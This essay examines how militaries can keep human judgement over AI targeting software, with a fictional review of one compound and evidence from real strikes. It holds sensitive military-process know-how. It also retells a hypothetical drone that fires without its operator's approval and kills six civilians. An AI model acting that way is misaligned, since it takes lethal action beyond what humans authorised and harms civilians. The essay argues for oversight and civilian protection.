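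The argument for fielding these tools quickly is serious. If a tool can find the launchers firing at a city, or warn planners about schools, people may die each week that it stays in a laboratory. Long tests can also become irrelevant, because a two-year evaluation of a language model would describe a model that nobody uses any more. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Chris Manning, an army research official, said that one new army programme works on the principle that "speed is more important than perfection".

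But the strategy goes further than this argument supports. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as if this were true of every system. That may be true of software that helps to shoot down missiles, but it is much less likely to be true of software that nominates houses as targets, where a mistake can kill a family and a delay may do very little harm. The strategy also makes future funding depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, although heavy use shows only that staff find a system helpful and does not establish that its nominations are right.

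A military can avoid choosing between years of testing and none by releasing a system in stages:

1. The software works through old cases whose truth testers know.
2. It runs alongside a real operation, but staff do not see its nominations until they have made their own decisions.
3. Staff use it for a narrow group of targets, such as radars far from any homes, and make an independent check of every nomination.
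4. They extend it to other targets and places one at a time, with a new test for each.

The amount of evidence required can grow with the possible harm. A run of 29 cases without an error is enough to rule out a terrible system before the second stage, while a system used on houses in a city might need 3,000. If results get worse, staff can go back a stage. The manual already provides for this by requiring testers to support automatic alerts and a return to earlier versions of the software. In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO also recommended repeated rounds of testing, with testers involved early and users giving feedback throughout.

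Releasing a system in stages has dangers too. Good results against isolated radars are little evidence of how it will perform against targets in apartment blocks, and commanders under pressure may skip a stage. People who live near the first targets also bear a risk they never agreed to. So somebody outside the operation has to be able to refuse the next stage, which requires a test office with enough staff, and rules that a board can't easily waive.

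Testing could also be much faster if a military prepared for it. The strategy calls for the newest models to reach forces within 30 days of their public release. Most of the work is collecting cases and establishing the truth about them, which a military can do before the next model appears. If checking a model's answer to one case then takes half an hour, four people could check 300 cases in about a week, and ten people could check 3,000 in just under four weeks. Automatic scoring would shorten this further. The military would have to keep adding new cases, because developers learn from repeated tests even when they never see the answers.

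The argument from urgency is strongest for a country like Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invasion and cannot choose when to fight. It is far weaker for the opening of the Iran campaign, because the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, Maven had been in use for years, and the naval base at Minab was a fixed target.

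## How can a targeting staff keep its judgement?

A system that did well in tests can still do badly in a headquarters where reviewers are rushed or cannot see where its information came from. Much depends on ordinary office arrangements, such as who sees what first, how many files reach a desk each day and who may refuse one. In the fictional nomination below, the staff has made these arrangements carefully, though any of them can become a formality.

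### A compound on the edge of a town

At six on a Monday morning, targeting software nominates a walled compound with two sheds and a small office. It labels the compound "drone workshop, 91 percent" and estimates that no civilians are present. A poorly designed screen would show the reviewer only this information, but this staff's screen also gives the source and age of every fact.

| Fact | Source | Age |
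|---|---|---|
| The compound is an army vehicle depot | Military database | 7 years |
| Vans arrive at night | Drone video | 2 to 12 days |
| A caller mentions "motors" | Intercepted call, machine translation | 5 days |
| No civilians are present | Calculated from the database entry | 7 years |

The table shows that the software's estimate of zero civilians is based on the assumption that nobody lives in an army depot. The estimate therefore depends on a record that is seven years old and may be out of date.

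Showing the source and date of each piece of information takes a lot of work, because developers have to preserve both through every step, and old databases may not contain them. Dates can also mislead. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a town's name last year, the record for a compound there may appear recent even though nobody re-examined the compound. The screen should therefore show when somebody last examined the compound.

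Warnings lose their effect if there are too many. If four records in ten carry an orange mark for old information, reviewers will soon ignore the mark. Arthur Holland Michel warns in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that very detailed displays of uncertainty can overload people and make their decisions worse. It may be better to mark old information only where a nomination depends on it.

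The wording of a probability could matter too. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests that an operator might react differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is an enemy than to a 5 percent chance that it is not. She doesn't test this, but showing both figures takes almost no effort.

### The analyst looks first

Before seeing the label and score, an analyst gets the drone video, the original audio of the call and a map, and has ten minutes to write down what the compound seems to be. The analyst writes, "Repair business. Some vans may be military. Can't tell what is inside." The label did not influence this view, and someone has to explain why the two differ.

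The analyst still knows that the software probably flagged the compound, since it would not otherwise be on the desk. The staff can make the first look a fairer test by mixing in places that the software did not nominate. If these make up one file in five, a staff handling 60 nominations a day must look at 75 places, which takes twelve and a half hours of analysts' time.

In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, participants gave their own answer first and still changed it in more than half of the disagreements. An analyst's first view should therefore stay in the file, with a reason for any later change. Even then, analysts may protect themselves by writing "possible military use" about everything. A supervisor is more likely to notice this by reading forty first views in a row than by reading them one at a time.

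Holland Michel thinks people may sometimes decide better when a system leaves them some searching or checking to do by hand. But he also cites research suggesting that people may be less critical of a system they set up themselves. Whoever chose the software's search settings should probably not review what it finds.

### A source the software did not use

A second analyst, who has not read the file, receives a new satellite image and is free to say what the place is used for now. The image shows vans and crates beside the north shed, tractors and irrigation pumps by the south shed, and washing on a line behind the office. The software may be right about the workshop, but a family seems to live on the site.

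Imagery specialists routinely compare new images with old ones, though Albergotti found it unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review at Minab. In its comments on Holland Michel's work, the ICRC argues that relying on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy the law. It wants users to be able to check the output against another source. Nadibaidze and colleagues also recommend that operators consider other data alongside the system's output.

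Neither recommendation specifies how different the other source has to be. A simple rule would require the reviewer to name a source the system did not use, and the software could leave the check marked incomplete if that source is on the system's list. This would not catch two sources copied from the same old record, so the reviewer also has to know where the new evidence came from.

The check takes half an hour of an analyst's time and may require a day's wait for a satellite to pass or for clouds to clear. In a busy week, reviewers will be tempted to reopen the original folder and count that as the check.

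### How many files fit into a day?

Suppose each nomination needs 90 minutes of work: 10 for the first look, 30 for the independent check, 30 to study the risk to civilians, and 20 for legal review and discussion. Twelve reviewers who each do eight hours of careful work a day can handle 64 nominations a day. If the software produces 300 a day, the staff can either cut the time for each to about 19 minutes or leave 236 waiting.

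To keep its judgement, the staff has to choose for itself which 64 files to review and let the rest wait. It can't just take the top 64 from the software's ranking. The commander could set the order according to the week's objectives, and have reviewers draw a few files at random from lower in the software's ranking to see what it misses.

A senior American targeting expert told Bloomberg that he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, each target gets 45 seconds instead of two minutes. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who repeat the figures, quote a description of the process as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Others may have studied the targets before they reached him, but two minutes was already very little time for his own review.

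Nadibaidze and colleagues doubt that militaries would accept a general limit on the pace of targeting, but they want limits in particular settings, especially populated areas. The idea is already familiar to soldiers. The ICRC cites a 2016 US Army guide on preventing civilian casualties in support of "tactical patience", which means slowing down to understand a situation before using force.

Daily limits tend to erode through exceptions. For example, an offensive begins, the limit rises to 100 "for this week", and nobody lowers it again. A minimum number of minutes per nomination is harder to evade, because it also lowers the daily total when reviewers are ill or posted elsewhere. The drawback is that forces will attack some lawful targets later and others never.

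### An officer for civilian harm

The compound's file then goes to an officer whose main job is to prevent civilian harm. The office where the family seems to live is 40 metres from the north shed. According to the software, the blast from the planned bomb would not reach it, but the officer asks what is in the crates.

Whether staff ask what a model leaves out has mattered in past strikes. In June 2015 an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. Holland Michel reports that the model used to estimate the harm did not allow for explosives in the factory going off. A military official later said that anyone who knew the target was a bomb factory should not have assumed the estimate was accurate. In a 2017 strike in Mosul that caused 105 civilian casualties, analysts knew that civilians were present but not that the building might contain explosives, so they might not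 have been able to say what the model left out.

For the compound, the officer tells planners to assume the crates will explode. The danger area now includes the office, so the attack can't go ahead as planned.

Planners can also treat an estimate as a requirement to meet, changing the weapon or the angle of attack until the predicted harm falls below a limit. They may do so in good faith, and the new plan may be safer, but Holland Michel points out that this can distract them from considering whether to strike at all. Showing the commander both the first and last estimates would make the adjustments visible.

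Posts like this officer's are easy to cut because nobody can identify the families they saved. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that criticism of the cuts may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help a small team get through more files, but it cannot replace an officer who can argue with a planner.

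Other governments are still working on the problem. In September 2026 a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. The United States helped found the effort but sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

### The commander's decision

By Tuesday evening the commander has a single page with the software's label and score, the analyst's first view, the new image and the officer's objection. The commander can approve the target, reject it or suspend it. Suspending it must be as easy as approving it, and if nobody answers, the target must remain unapproved.

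Trabucco describes a fictional case in which the opposite happens. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and prompts its operator for permission to strike before then. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer and kills six civilians.

Because the compound can't move, the commander suspends the nomination and asks for a drone to watch the site for two days. The video shows soldiers loading small attack drones from the north shed at night. The family leaves for a market each morning and returns in the afternoon. On Thursday evening the commander approves an attack on the north shed alone, to be carried out the next morning with a smaller bomb. The crew must call it off if they see anyone in the yard.

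The commander has set most of the terms in advance and left one judgement for the last moment. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, recommend a similar approach in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They distinguish "prior control", before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", while it is happening. Prior control allows more time for thought but relies on older information. They would make as many moral decisions as possible early and leave room for late adjustments.

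They also stress that people need enough time and information to make the decisions they are given. A crew told only to hit a "drone workshop" might see someone in the yard and assume it was a soldier. If the crew know about the family, they have a reason to look again.

People below the commander also need some authority. Any reviewer could have the right to put a 24-hour hold on a strike against a fixed target, and only new evidence, not an order from above, could end the hold sooner. At Minab, where commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings that the intelligence was old, such a rule could have forced someone to request a new image.

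Holds will sometimes delay good strikes, and a nervous reviewer could place too many. In the long run, reviewers are more likely to place too few. If an analyst who often objects gets a poor performance report, colleagues will learn not to use their right to hold a target.

### After the strike

On Friday morning the bomb destroys the north shed, and a second explosion follows. Staff can quickly confirm the hit, but they also have to find out whether the shed was what the file claimed and whether anyone else was hurt. The second explosion supports the claim about the crates, but video from above may not show an injured neighbour, so staff also look for local reports and give residents a way to contact them.

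The Washington Post, quoted by Defense One (2026), reported that AI tools in the Iran war helped to assess bomb damage as well as pick targets. This could speed up assessment, but detecting a collapsed roof does not establish that the building was a workshop. If staff use the same records to nominate a target and to assess the strike, they can miss the same mistake twice.

The findings should go into every database that lists the compound, and back to the analysts who wrote the first views, so that they learn how often they and the software were right. Developers have to use the findings more carefully, because if they treat every target that forces struck as a correct nomination, they will train the next version of the software on the last one's mistakes. Holland Michel warns that feeding a biased system's results back into it can amplify the bias.

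Investigators can reconstruct a decision if the staff keeps a log of it. The log should record which reports the software used and left out, which version was running, and what each person saw and for how long. Central Command has made a statement about Maven's part in the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked individual strikes to the software. Iraq's government said civilian sites were among those hit. With a good log, an investigator could find out what Maven had contributed to the nomination of each target.

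Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend regular audits of how people and systems work together. Reading logs takes far more work than storing them, so an auditor could read twenty files a month, chosen at random to include strikes that seemed to go well. Auditors who read only the files on disasters would not learn whether the shortcuts they find there are common in other strikes.

Slow inquiries also prevent learning. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats CNN's report that the military delayed an intelligence review after the school strike in Minab. A full investigation may reasonably take months, but a staff could correct its record of a building within days, without assigning blame.

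A targeting staff's ability to learn from its strikes also depends on which deaths are counted. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this figure excludes everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A staff can't use that figure to learn about the boat strikes.

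### Staying alert, and stopping

According to Holland Michel, after a long run of correct outputs people tend to dismiss the possibility that the next one is wrong, even when they know the error rate. One visible mistake can have the opposite effect. If a system wrongly warns that civilians are near a target, its users may ignore the next warning, which could be right.

A staff can break up a long run of real nominations by planting false ones in the daily queue, much as airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A planted file could lead to a strike, so a controller must remove every one before it reaches the commander, and the system must prevent anyone from assigning a weapon to it.

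Reviewers could also work without the software for one day a month. They would get through far fewer files, but they would learn which skills had faded and whether they could cope if an enemy disrupted the system. Commanders will want to cancel these days during an offensive, when people are relying on the software most. Practice also has limits, as Holland Michel cites a review which found that training does little against some deeply rooted biases.

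The staff should decide in advance what would make it suspend the system. Reasonable conditions include:

- Reviewers catch 12 or fewer of the 20 errors planted in a month, after catching 80 percent in tests. If they were still as good as before, this would happen by luck only about one month in thirty.
- A strike hits the wrong thing and nobody can explain why within a week.
- Developers change the model, or an important data source disappears, and nobody has repeated the tests.
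- The number of reviewers falls below the number in the tests.

Someone outside the operation should apply these conditions, since a commander has strong reasons to reinterpret them during a campaign. A suspension can be partial. For example, the staff might stop new nominations in towns but keep the software's warnings about schools and clinics.

### How strong is the evidence?

There seems to be no published trial of these safeguards in a working targeting staff. Van Diggelen and colleagues developed some of their design methods with soldiers, but their case study was a search and rescue task. The support for each safeguard comes from other settings, past accidents or reasoning.

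| Safeguard | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Source and age of each fact | Reasoning, and past strikes based on old records |
| Analyst's view before the machine's | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Independent check | Past strikes and simple arithmetic; no trial of how much it catches |
| Fewer nominations | Accidents under time pressure; nothing that fixes the right number of minutes |
| Civilian-harm staff | Investigations and the judgement of officials |
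| Authority to hold a target | Mostly reasoning |
| Logs and audits | Mostly reasoning |
| Practice without the system | Studies of lost skills, mainly in medicine |
| Assessment after strikes | Investigations that found repeated causes of harm |
| Conditions for suspension | Reasoning |

The independent check has the strongest argument behind it, since it takes no experiment to show that rereading a record won't reveal an error in it. Having an analyst look first is less certain to help, because people so often abandon their first answer, although experimenters have studied it more. A military that could adopt only a few of these safeguards should probably start with the check and the time to do it.

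### Does the slower side lose?

Many officers would object that the compound took more than four days. An enemy who decides in minutes can attack first and move before anyone can strike back. If a rocket launcher survives because somebody wanted another photograph, it may fire at a city, and the people it kills matter as much as the family behind the office.

People cannot keep up with some tasks. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the examples of defence against hypersonic missiles, operations in computer networks, and swarms with too many robots for people to steer. In Ukraine, according to a study cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, there are in practice only two to five seconds between identifying a target and engaging it. Human approval in so short a time may be a formality, and a commander can do more by setting limits beforehand.

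Most of these examples belong to the narrow loop. The time available for target development is often much longer, as these rough estimates suggest.

| Target | Time before the chance is lost | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Seconds | Set the area and type of target in advance |
| Launcher preparing to fire | Minutes | Look through a second sensor |
| Loaded truck on a road | Minutes to hours | Follow it and watch where it stops |
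| Commander at a meeting | Hours | Check who else is in the building |
| Factory, bridge or naval base | Days to years | Complete every check |

Staff can usually check a fixed building without haste, even when the attack on it is urgent. The best argument for treating such a building as urgent is that an attacker wants to hit everything at once on the first night of a war, because aircraft leave their hangars and officers leave their headquarters once the first bombs fall. But staff usually know about these buildings long before, so they can examine them in the preceding weeks and order a last image shortly before the attack.

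Checking each target would also take less work than it sounds. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, including 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. Half an hour on each of the 13,000 would take 6,500 hours, which fifteen people working twelve-hour shifts could do over the 38 days. The industrial targets alone would need only two people. If each check took two hours, the whole list would need 57 people.

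This calculation leaves out the wait for images and assumes that the work is spread evenly. The first day had by far the most targets, and a staff would have to finish checking those before the war began. Still, a military with the money for 13,000 strikes could afford a few dozen more analysts.

Software could free up the extra time for judgement. Cukor estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time assembling data, which leaves 18 minutes for analysis in ten hours of work. If software assembles the data in five minutes and people then spend 90 minutes judging it, they finish about six times as fast as before and spend five times as long on analysis. Most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for new evidence, and reviewers can work on other files in the meantime.

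Caution will still lead to deaths in some cases. A staff that checks every launcher twice will miss the chance to strike some of them, and an enemy without the same scruples will not wait. For those targets, a military needs a faster route with fewer checks and tighter limits on where crews may attack.

People will put targets that aren't urgent on the fast route, because calling a target urgent is the easiest way past the queue. Anyone who uses the route should have to write down when the chance to strike will disappear, and why. Forces will not get to every urgent target in time, so the staff can later check whether the ones they missed have moved. If nine out of ten are still where they were, people are using the fast route to avoid the checks.
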